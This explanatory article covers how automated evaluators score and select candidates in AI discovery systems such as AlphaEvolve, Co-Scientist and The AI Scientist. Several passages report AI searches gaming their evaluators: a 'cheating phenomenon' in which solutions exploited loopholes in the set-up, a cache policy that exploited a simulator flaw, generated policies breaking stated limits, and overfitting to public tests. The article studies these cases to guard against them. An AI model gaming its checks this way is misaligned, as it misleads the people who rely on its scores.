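# Automated evaluators in the evolutionary and tournament search of AI discovery systems

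## Searching for discoveries with an automated judge

AI discovery systems look for new scientific or engineering results by producing many attempts and keeping the best. The attempts, or candidates, may be computer programs, hypotheses, experiments or whole research papers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generates them. An automated evaluator, meaning any procedure that scores or compares candidates without a person, then selects the ones from which the next round starts. Google's AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist work this way, as do the AI Scientist systems from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, but these systems differ greatly in what they produce and how they judge it.

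### The loop

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaEvolve with a small problem in graph theory that illustrates the mechanism. The goal is to join pairs of 50 points with as many lines, called edges, as possible without making a triangle or a closed circuit of four edges.

The obvious method, hill-climbing, starts from a random graph and adds or removes one edge at a time. It keeps each change that raises the score, which is the number of edges minus a penalty for any triangles or four-cycles. It stops at the first graph that no single change improves, which may be far from the best one.

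Evolutionary search applies the same idea to programs. The candidates are now short Python programs that each output a graph. The language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator runs each new program and scores its graph by counting the edges and subtracting the penalties. High-scoring programs join the pool used for later prompts, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times.

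One call to a language model takes far more computation than flipping an edge in a graph, but a search among programs often needs thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the graphs worth finding often have short descriptions as code, while most of the countless messy graphs on which hill-climbing gets stuck do not. A search among programs can therefore skip most of the messy graphs.

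The known answer to this puzzle is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, in which each of the 50 points has exactly seven neighbours, making 50 × 7 / 2 = 175 edges. No 50-point graph without triangles or four-cycles can have more. In such a graph, a point, its neighbours and their other neighbours must all be different points. If every point has seven neighbours, that makes 1 + 7 + 7 × 6 = 50 points, exactly the number available; eight neighbours each would require 65. An averaging argument covers graphs whose points have unequal numbers of neighbours. So if a run ever reported 176 edges, the evaluator would have a bug.

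Open problems rarely have a check this tight for catching false results. For one inequality that Georgiev and colleagues worked on, earlier work had shown only that the best possible constant lies between 1.28 and 1.50992, so a false result within that range would not have contradicted anything known.

### Code that measures and models that give opinions

The judge in the graph problem is a program evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and computes a number from what the candidate does. It gives the same number every time it runs on the same graph, and a comment in the candidate's code claiming that the graph is valid doesn't change that number. In the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe some evaluators that take seconds and others that train an entire machine-learning model, and they consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours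 on a single candidate.

A program evaluator measures only what its author specified, and for many questions nobody can write one. For example, no script can determine whether a hypothesis about liver fibrosis is true. Novikov and colleagues therefore treat tasks that require manual experiments as outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

A language-model judge reads a candidate and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. It can respond to qualities such as novelty or clarity that no one knows how to compute. Its verdict is based on text and may be wrong about the science. A change of wording may also shift the verdict even when the substance stays the same.

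The AI Scientist includes an Automated Reviewer, a language model that reads a machine-learning paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared its recommendations with a conference's actual decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from a consistency experiment at another conference, was 17%. The Automated Reviewer also rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. Conference decisions are themselves noisy, so none of these figures is a pure error rate. Still, a lenient judge is poorly suited to guiding a search, because the search keeps whatever the judge accepts.

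Many systems mix the two kinds of judge. AlphaEvolve users can add grades from a language model for properties that are hard to score with code, such as a program's simplicity. In the second version of The AI Scientist, code runs each experiment and records the results, but a language model chooses which experiment to carry forward. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) lists performance metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots among the criteria for this choice. The model can therefore choose badly even when the measurements are accurate.

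Judges also differ in whether they score candidates or compare them. A scoring judge gives each candidate its own number, so results from the beginning and end of a run can be measured on the same scale. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. A series of these comparisons makes a tournament, which needs a rule for converting wins and losses into a ranking. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Comparison suits language-model judges because picking the better of two candidates tends to be easier to do consistently, over hundreds of judgments, than rating each candidate out of ten. The drawback is that a ranking only measures candidates against each other. A graph with 175 edges is good regardless of what else the run produced, but the top hypothesis in a weak field may still be poor.

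### The systems and their makers

Google DeepMind researchers published FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in 2023. It used the loop described above to find new solutions to the cap set problem (how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line) and better rules for packing items into bins. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. Each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and the search used millions of language-model samples.

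Google DeepMind announced a much larger successor, *AlphaEvolve*, on 14 May 2025. Novikov and colleagues report that it evolves entire files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours evaluating a candidate on many machines at once. They tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own chips and software, and opened it to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. A customer provides a working program to improve and a script that scores the variants (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

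Co-Scientist is also Google's, but its candidates are hypotheses in prose, mainly in the life sciences. Google researchers first described it in February 2025, and a paper in *Nature* followed on 19 May 2026. Some copies of the Gemini language model propose hypotheses, while others criticise them, hold simulated debates over pairs of them or rework the leading ones. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that the system can explore thousands of research directions and uses most of its computation to check claims against scientific literature and data. This checking makes the hypotheses better grounded, but researchers still have to test the leading ones in a laboratory.

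Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with academic partners at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, the first version appeared in August 2024 and ran its experiments in sequence, starting from human-written code. The second version, released in April 2025, dropped the starting code and added tree search, which keeps a branching record of attempts and chooses which one to extend next. Lu and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account in *Nature* in March 2026.

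Its best-known result is a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team submitted three papers, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team had arranged in advance to withdraw all three papers. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the automated judges did not make the selection alone. The team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

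### What hard selection does to a measure

All of these systems depend on a score or ranking that stands in for something else, such as a correct algorithm or a true hypothesis. Selecting hard on such a measure can favour candidates that raise the measure without improving what it stands for, even if it was a good guide before anyone selected on it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

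If the evaluator in the earlier graph problem mistakenly checked for triangles but not four-cycles, it would give the best possible score to a graph that splits the 50 points into two halves and joins every point in one half to every point in the other. This graph has no triangles, but it contains 90,000 of the forbidden four-cycles. It has 625 edges, far above the true maximum of 175.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The two-halves graph is a standard textbook example, so a language model is quite likely to propose it, and once it does, the loop will keep it and build on it. The missing check might never matter with a handful of candidates, but a search of thousands would very likely run into it. Even an evaluator without a bug can mislead the search, because when scores depend partly on chance, the top candidate of a thousand ranks first partly through luck.

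Practitioners also warn that evolutionary search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure" (InfoQ, 2026), for instance with fast code that is wrong in ways the tests miss. Novikov and colleagues are more confident in the AlphaEvolve white paper, where they write that automatic evaluation lets the system avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. That is true of errors the evaluator can detect. Georgiev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on AlphaEvolve, report a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical runs, in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Their account seems the better guide to what happens when the evaluator misses something.

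### Optimising while the system is in use

In AI, Goodhart's law is familiar from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the habit of exploiting it can become part of the weights and remain there when the model is used elsewhere.

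An ordinary chatbot uses a model with that kind of training, but it writes one answer, which doesn't have to outscore others before the user reads it. A discovery system returns the candidate that scored highest among hundreds or thousands, so it optimises while people are using it, usually without changing the model's weights. The store of candidates and the prompts that draw on it change from round to round.

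This has one reassuring consequence. If the evaluator turns out to be faulty, its owner can repair it, discard the run and start again with the same model, which has learned nothing from the episode. (The separation is not complete. AlphaEvolve found ways to speed up the training of the language model underneath it, so results of a search can reach later models by way of their infrastructure.)

In an evolutionary search, one freak candidate can immediately rank first and become the parent of the next generation, whereas reinforcement learning generally has to reward a behaviour repeatedly before it becomes a habit. Each new problem also needs a new evaluator. AlphaEvolve's cloud customers write their own and run them on their own side, so even careful testing of the model by Google before release cannot reveal a flaw in an evaluator that a customer writes later. Better models may not help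 either. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better as the underlying language model improves, but a model that proposes better algorithms can presumably also propose subtler ways to exploit the evaluator, and the score is the search's only means of distinguishing the two.

The damage a flawed judge does depends partly on the search budget, which is the number of candidates, evaluations or comparisons in a run and the computing behind them. Budgets vary widely even among AlphaEvolve's customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the Dutch retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts within 200 iterations, while the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. The damage also depends on how easily a candidate can score well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Such a candidate is an evaluator exploit,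 and many sources call the practice reward hacking. Assessing these systems therefore requires knowing how much search people run against the judges and where candidates have already exploited them.

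## How AlphaEvolve scores and selects programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve white paper defines the user's evaluator as a function *h* that maps a solution to a set of numbers, called metrics, which the search tries to maximise. This is usually a Python function named `evaluate`.

The user also encloses each editable part of the starting program between two comments, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`. The code outside these blocks stays fixed. In the white paper's example, that includes `evaluate`, so the language model can't rewrite the function that scores its work.

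The starting program has to run, but it can be crude. The white paper allows single-line functions that return a constant, but Google Cloud, in its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, asks customers for code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a very good starting program hinders the search because it leaves little room for improvement.

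### One candidate through the loop

The white paper illustrates the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The database supplies a parent program to edit and other programs as inspiration. The prompt sampler then puts these programs and their scores into a prompt. In the example, an earlier program has an accuracy of 79.6% and an average score of 0.513, and the parent has 86.2% and 0.624. The prompt also contains a request for a new idea to improve the code.

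Users can add equations, code snippets or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the prompt sampler picks among them at random to make the replies more varied. AlphaEvolve can have the language model write some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database.

Gemini returns an explanation and a list of edits. Each edit contains the exact passage to replace and the new text, so a small change doesn't require rewriting a long file. In the example, the explanation is that the network has only three main building blocks. The edits replace them with six and add weight decay, a standard way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

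AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a child program. The evaluator then runs the child, which here means training the network and measuring the result. AlphaEvolve stores the child in the database with its scores and output, and may later use it as a parent.

Accounts differ on how selective this last step is. The white paper's pseudocode adds every child program to the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, instead describes adding only correct, top-ranked programs.

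The edits come from a mixture of models. In 2025 Google DeepMind paired Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and produced many candidates, with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally supplied better ones. Cloud customers can combine up to two models. If they choose none, experiments created from 29 September 2026 use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those created from 26 October use Gemini 4 Argon. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also called a cheaper one. They attribute this to the cheaper model's ideas being more varied, though worse on average.

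### Inside the evaluation

In principle, AlphaEvolve can evaluate a candidate by running *h* on it. But when *h* needs a lot of computing, most of that computing would go to programs that score poorly. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. A new program first runs on a small case, which exposes crashes and obvious faults, and reaches each later stage only if its results so far are good enough. The cascade drops a program that does badly on the early tests, even if it would have done well on the harder ones.

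Splitting one evaluation across many machines shortens the wait for a score, though it doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. For example, the machines can run the same search algorithm from many random starting points at once. Each generation builds on the scores of the last, so a shorter wait allows more generations in the same time.

Google DeepMind's work on matrix multiplication aimed to multiply two grids of numbers using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The evaluator ran each evolved program from several random starts and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the share of starts that reached it. Suppose two programs both get down to 49 multiplications, one in a tenth of its starts and the other in half. The second scores higher, so the search can make progress even when the lowest count doesn't improve.

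The evaluator also rounded every entry in the solution to the nearest whole or half number, because otherwise a program could score well with a procedure that was only approximately right. The search produced an exact method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm is applied repeatedly.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores programs by running code, but it can also use optional language-model grades for properties such as simplicity. It can add these grades to the other scores or use them to discard programs below some standard. A filter can wrongly keep or discard a program, but AlphaEvolve still selects among the remaining programs by their measured scores. When a grade counts as a score, the search favors programs that raise it, and a program may be able to do so by merely looking simple to the language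 model.

### Keeping different programs alive

If AlphaEvolve always edited its highest-scoring program, its database would soon fill with near copies of that program, and the search would get stuck once that program could not be improved further. The white paper describes a database inspired by two older methods for avoiding this.

One of them, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into bins and keeps the best in each. If programs are binned by length, a 30-line program with a modest score can survive because no other program in its bin scores higher, and its idea remains available for later prompts. The encryption paper names program length and code complexity as the properties that AlphaEvolve balances against the score. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* instead describes the database as keeping the best program for each metric, and the white paper doesn't specify which is standard.

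The other method divides the population into islands, groups that evolve separately. A program that does well early can take over its own island without immediately displacing programs on the other islands. *The Outer Loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, adds that AlphaEvolve resets the islands from time to time.

When the evaluator returns several metrics, the database also tracks the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no other program is at least as good on every metric and better on one. Suppose program A is 95% accurate and takes 120 milliseconds, B is 93% accurate and takes 40, and C is 92% accurate and takes 60. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is more accurate and faster. Customers can set how often AlphaEvolve picks parent programs from the frontier. Google Cloud advises using three to five metrics, because with many more, almost every program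 is on the frontier and the search has little direction.

Google DeepMind found that extra metrics often improve results even when the user cares about only one metric. The white paper suggests this may be because programs that do well on different metrics tend to be built differently, and showing the model a mixture of them prompts more varied ideas. But this variety doesn't protect against a flawed metric, because the same evaluator scores the programs in every bin and island.

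### Programs that search and programs that generalise

For mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues use two set-ups, and a score means something different in each.

In search mode, each evolved program is a search method. The evaluator gives it a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds, such as a dense packing of circles. One slow call to Gemini can thus lead to a search through millions of objects that takes little computation. The program usually starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. This favours programs that explore widely early in a run and programs that make fine adjustments later. A program's score therefore depends partly on when in the run it appeared. A program that wins late might do badly if it had to start from scratch, though this hardly matters if the user only wants the object.

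The mode worked well on a puzzle about placing points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a layout with 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had failed to find one after months of attempts. AlphaEvolve found a 112-point layout in a few days. Georgiev and colleagues had helped by telling it that good layouts were probably nearly symmetrical, with most points near the edge.

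In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that solves the problem at any size. The evaluator runs each program on many sizes and averages the results, so a trick that works at only one size scores poorly. The user wants the program itself, because it may contain a general formula. This mode is harder, but Georgiev and colleagues credit it with some of their most exciting results. One was a construction for the Nikodym problem, which concerns sets of points containing many lines. That construction prompted a separate paper by their co-author Terence Tao.

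### A scoring function worked through

One generalizer problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, has a score simple enough to calculate by hand. The task is to place non-overlapping rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible.

The evaluator adds a penalty to the number of tiles. If any tiles overlap, the penalty is infinite. Otherwise it depends on *u*, the number of uncovered squares in a row or column, which should be 1:

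cost = number of tiles + the sum of |1 − *u*| over all rows and columns

Here are four layouts on a 4 × 4 grid. The first is a single tile covering the grid. The second has two tiles, each two squares high and three wide, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right. The third leaves the diagonal open and fills the space on either side with strips one square high. The last is a pinwheel, with a 2 × 2 tile in the centre and four two-square tiles around it.

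| Layout | Tiles | Penalty | Cost | Cost if the penalty counted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large tile | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Two tiles in opposite corners | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Open diagonal | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pinwheel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The pinwheel has the lowest possible cost. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3 tiles, which gives 5 for a 4 × 4 grid. Because AlphaEvolve maximises scores, the evaluator must return the negative of this cost, so that −5 ranks above −6.

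The two-tile layout is invalid because its outer columns have two uncovered squares each and its inner columns have none. It still has the same cost as the valid layout with the open diagonal. Scoring a nearly valid layout this well helps the search, which can improve the layout step by step. But someone who sees only a cost of 6 can't tell whether the layout is valid.

The last column shows that the invalid two-tile layout would win if the penalty counted half as much. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns customers that ignoring a constraint can score higher than respecting it. It recommends making the penalty much larger and, if the problem persists, stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. That statement can change what the model proposes but doesn't affect how programs are scored.

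Georgiev and colleagues averaged normalised scores over small and large grids. Without normalisation, the 2025 × 2025 grid, which needs at least 2,112 tiles, would have far outweighed the 4 × 4 grid in the average. They scored only grids whose side length was a perfect square, and the resulting program was unreliable at other sizes.

### What Google asks of a score

Google Cloud sets three main requirements for customers' scores. The score should be a single number that rises whenever the solution improves. It should be deterministic, so that the same candidate always gets the same score. And it must be computed by code in the evaluator, "never by the LLM, and never by a person". Customers may return several metrics, but one headline score still tracks the run's reported progress.

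Running times vary slightly from one run to the next, so a score based on them takes some effort to make deterministic. Google Cloud suggests warming up the hardware and taking the best of several runs. For simulations, it recommends fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of chance events. This makes the score repeatable, but a program may become tuned to that sequence and do worse on others.

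A good score also needs to distinguish between failed attempts. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another, the search succeeded faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with a count of the touching cylinders. A small improvement in the arrangement changes the distances but usually leaves the count the same.

Google's guidance conflicts on how to score incorrect programs. *Quantify the optimization target* calls for a hard gate that gives a wrong program a failing score however fast it is, and describes this as the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, with a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, and favours soft penalties even for absolute constraints.

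Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but combining them carelessly can let an incorrect program outscore a correct one. If the score adds the share of tests passed to the speed-up, a correct program that runs 1.2 times as fast gets 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2, while one that passes only 80% of the tests but runs 1.5 times as fast gets 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. A sensible compromise is to give partial credit for correctness but count speed only once every test passes.

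For goals that are a matter of taste, Google Cloud suggests conjoint analysis, a technique better known from market research. An expert picks the better output from each of several pairs. The user then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert's choices from measurable features of the outputs, and uses that model as the score. Google Cloud warns against using a language model's grades directly because they are "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". This is more cautious than the 2025 white paper, which offers such grades as an ordinary option.

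The fitted model is faster and more consistent than a language model, but it may not be much harder to exploit. It was fitted only to the pairs the expert saw, and a successful search produces outputs unlike any of them, so the scores for those outputs are guesses about what the expert would have preferred.

How long this takes depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of effort to discover the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions. Both accounts could be accurate if experts can write a first evaluator quickly but need much longer to find the constraints it omits.

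### What a high score certifies

A high score shows that the candidate did well on the evaluator's tests under the conditions of the run. For some problems, that can establish a mathematical result. If the evaluator correctly counts the edges of a graph and finds no forbidden shapes, then a legal graph of that size exists, regardless of how the search found it. Similarly, anyone can check the exact matrix method by multiplying it out.

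A score can't prove that no better solution exists. In the tiling problem, the harder part is proving that no layout uses fewer tiles, and AlphaEvolve has no way to attempt that proof.

A score also doesn't measure novelty, because the evaluator doesn't compare programs with the literature. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a team at Old Dominion University whose AlphaEvolve run arrived at the Kannisto model of old-age mortality, published in the 1990s. The team calls this an independent rediscovery made with no prior knowledge of that literature. But Gemini was trained on an enormous body of text that may well have included the Kannisto model, and the score would be the same whether Gemini derived the model or recalled it.

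Even for the 48-multiplication method, the claim to novelty depends on knowledge from outside the evaluator. According to a footnote in the white paper, methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. The new method is treated as a separate advance because those earlier methods can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger grids.

When a program is meant for wider use, its score covers only the inputs the evaluator tried. Generalizer mode averages the score over many sizes, which makes success at other sizes more plausible, but a claim about every size needs a proof.

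### What survives selection

A rising score also doesn't show what kind of change produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recording 121 complete runs of four openly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve itself. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten from programming contests, with 100 rounds each and five language models.

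Most of the programs that the runs generated were not ancestors of the winning program. The winning program descended from the starting code in a median of only six steps in mathematics and four in programming. The typical run made a big gain and then plateaued. The runs also often restored deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

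Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several. The most common type was tuning, or adjusting numbers in the program without changing its method. Structural changes to the algorithm were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score compared with other edits. Edits that brought in an outside software library did best, at 3.58 times the odds. That figure is less reliable, because there were only 104 such edits and this was the one type where the model's labels failed a check against human labels.

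The researchers tested how much of the progress came from tuning by taking intermediate programs from mathematical runs and letting a standard optimiser adjust their numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases compared. On one geometry problem, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. On these problems, tuning could have achieved much of what the later rounds did with less computation.

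The evolutionary search still helps. When Google DeepMind switched it off in AlphaEvolve and gave the model the same starting program every time, results fell on both problems tested. The programs that Pelleriti and colleagues tuned also came from an evolutionary search, which may have produced the structure that made them worth tuning. A fair test of a claimed algorithmic discovery would measure how much tuning alone can improve an earlier program.

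The programming contests allowed a further test because they have a second, private set of cases that the search never saw. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems Pelleriti and colleagues checked, meaning that their gains on the public cases did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, one system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 although its public score had gone up.

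## From a winning score to production code at Google

A company needs more than a high score before it relies on an evolved program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve white paper describes four engineering projects at Google: assigning jobs to machines, splitting up matrix multiplications, simplifying a circuit on a chip and speeding up compiled code. Google adopted the results of the first three. For compiled code, the white paper reports a speed-up but no deployment.

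In all four projects, the search ran before any deployment. Engineers release the winning code much as they would release a colleague's, and it then runs without the evaluator. This keeps the code fast and predictable, but mistakes in the evaluator may already have shaped it. For example, if a rule ignores some overhead because the simulator left it out, the rule will keep making the same poor choices until an engineer notices and replaces it. Engineers cannot replace a faulty circuit in a chip after manufacture.

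### Scheduling jobs in Borg

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines across its data centres. Each job requests some processor capacity and some memory. Once a machine runs out of memory, it can't take another job even if half its processor cores are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded.

Borg uses a short function to rank the machines that could take a job. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the function then in production and evolved a replacement. In the formula below, *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory:

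score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The ratios *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* penalise imbalance, because they add up to 2 when the two shares are equal and to more when they differ (4.25 if *c* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.2, for example). Adding *c* and *m* themselves penalises machines with little room to spare.

Here is how the function would rank five machines for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

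| Machine | Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| C | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | nothing |
| D | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |
| E | 5 cores, 80 GB | 0.80 | 0.20 | −5.25 | 1 core, 64 GB |

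Machine E ranks last because the job would leave it with 64 GB of memory but only one core. D would have the opposite imbalance. The job would fit C exactly, leaving no unused cores or memory, so a traditional packing rule called best fit would choose it. The evolved function ranks A and B higher, which are equally balanced but have more room. The white paper doesn't explain why this ranking helps. It describes the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company's data centres might need a different one.

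During the search, a simulator scored each function using historical snapshots of jobs and machines across Google's fleet. Google DeepMind then tested the winning function on more recent data that the search had not used. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

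After this test, Google rolled the function out to its entire fleet and measured the effect there. It reports that the function recovers otherwise stranded resources equal to an average of 0.7% of the fleet's total computing resources. The white paper doesn't give the share of the fleet that would otherwise be stranded, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the stranded resources the function recovers.

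This project has the best evidence of the four because the gain persisted on real machines after release. Google DeepMind says the function had been in production for over a year by May 2025. But the company gives no margin of error and doesn't explain how it estimated what would have been stranded without the new function.

Google DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the decisions. It reports that the evolved code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. Readable code also lets engineers find faults that a score can miss. For example, the function as published would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, but a simulator would reveal this only if its data included such a job.

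### Splitting up matrix multiplications

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation efficiently on a particular kind of chip. Training Gemini relies on a matrix-multiplication kernel that runs on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The kernel divides a large multiplication into blocks, and their size affects how well the chip balances calculation against moving data. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler.

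Engineers had either repeated the search for good sizes whenever the shapes changed or written a rule by hand to choose them. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so this project didn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. The rule changes how the kernel divides the work but not the mathematical operation it performs, so Google DeepMind treats the kernel as correct by construction.

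The matrix shapes came from existing users of the kernel. Google DeepMind used half of them in the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on other shapes. It reports an average speed-up of 23% over the expert-written rule but doesn't give separate figures for the two halves, so readers can't tell how large the gain was on the shapes kept for testing.

The faster kernel reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The two percentages imply that the kernel had taken up roughly 4% or 5% of training time. Google has put the rule into production. It also reports that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering work to days, from "several months" according to the white paper or "weeks" according to the announcement published the same week.

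### A circuit in the TPU

For the hardware project, AlphaEvolve edited code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, for an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. The aim was to reduce its area and power consumption without changing what it computes.

AlphaEvolve found a simple way to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit. Testing a sample of inputs is a weak safeguard for such a change, because a circuit that gives a wrong answer for even one rare input is faulty. Google DeepMind required the final proposal to pass "robust verification methods" showing that the circuit still worked correctly, but it doesn't name them. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google then integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

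The white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. It also says that synthesis tools, which turn a circuit description into a detailed design, independently found the same improvement later in the process. AlphaEvolve may therefore not have made the finished chip any smaller or more efficient. Google DeepMind presents the result as evidence that AlphaEvolve can find such improvements earlier.

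Google DeepMind made a stronger claim a year later, in its impact report of 7 May 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. The report doesn't make clear whether this is the same circuit, and again gives no measurements. It also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs.

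### Attention code from a compiler

Attention lets a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, relate parts of its input to one another. Google uses a fast version called FlashAttention. A compiler translates the FlashAttention code through several intermediate forms before it runs. Engineers use these forms for debugging and don't normally edit them, but AlphaEvolve edited them directly.

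The project covered one configuration of a widely used model, running on graphics processors to answer users' requests. The evaluator timed the code and compared each edited version's output with the original's on random inputs. Random inputs can miss rare failures, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Google DeepMind reports that the attention kernel became 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The 2025 announcement gives the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%. The overall gain depends on how much time each part took, which the white paper doesn't state. The paper reports no tests on other configurations and describes using the improvements in existing compilers as a possibility.

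### What Google reported in 2026

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure. The company's impact report credits the system with better policies for managing processor caches, less data written to storage by the Spanner database, and compiler strategies that shrink software by nearly 9%. The report gives no methods for these results, but two research papers that share contributors with it appear to describe the cache and compiler work.

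A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and a replacement policy decides what to remove when it is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) evolved such policies and measured the processor's speed in a widely used simulator. One policy, found in two days, ran a set of public Google workloads 8.2% faster than the usual policy of removing the least recently used data, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. The paper's headline gain of 5.3% is the difference between the two. When the simulated processor didn't load data in advance, the difference fell to 3.1 percentage points.

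The impact report compares the two days with months of human effort, but Gupta and colleagues don't describe a human attempt at the same task. In their final check, they simulated 75 million instructions per workload, up from 20 million during the search. They used the same 11 workloads, so the check tested whether the gain lasted over longer runs but not whether it carried over to other software.

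People also had to check that hardware could implement the winning policies, because the language models sometimes produced policies that broke the limits in their instructions. An earlier apparent winner had exploited a flaw in the simulator. All the reported gains come from simulation rather than a physical chip.

Gupta and colleagues also propose continuing to optimise a policy after the chip is in use, by adjusting some of its constants for each workload. In simulation, this gave a 2.4% gain over the best earlier policy on a standard set of benchmark programs. However, they tuned and tested the constants on the same recordings of those programs, so the result doesn't show how well the settings would work on new ones.

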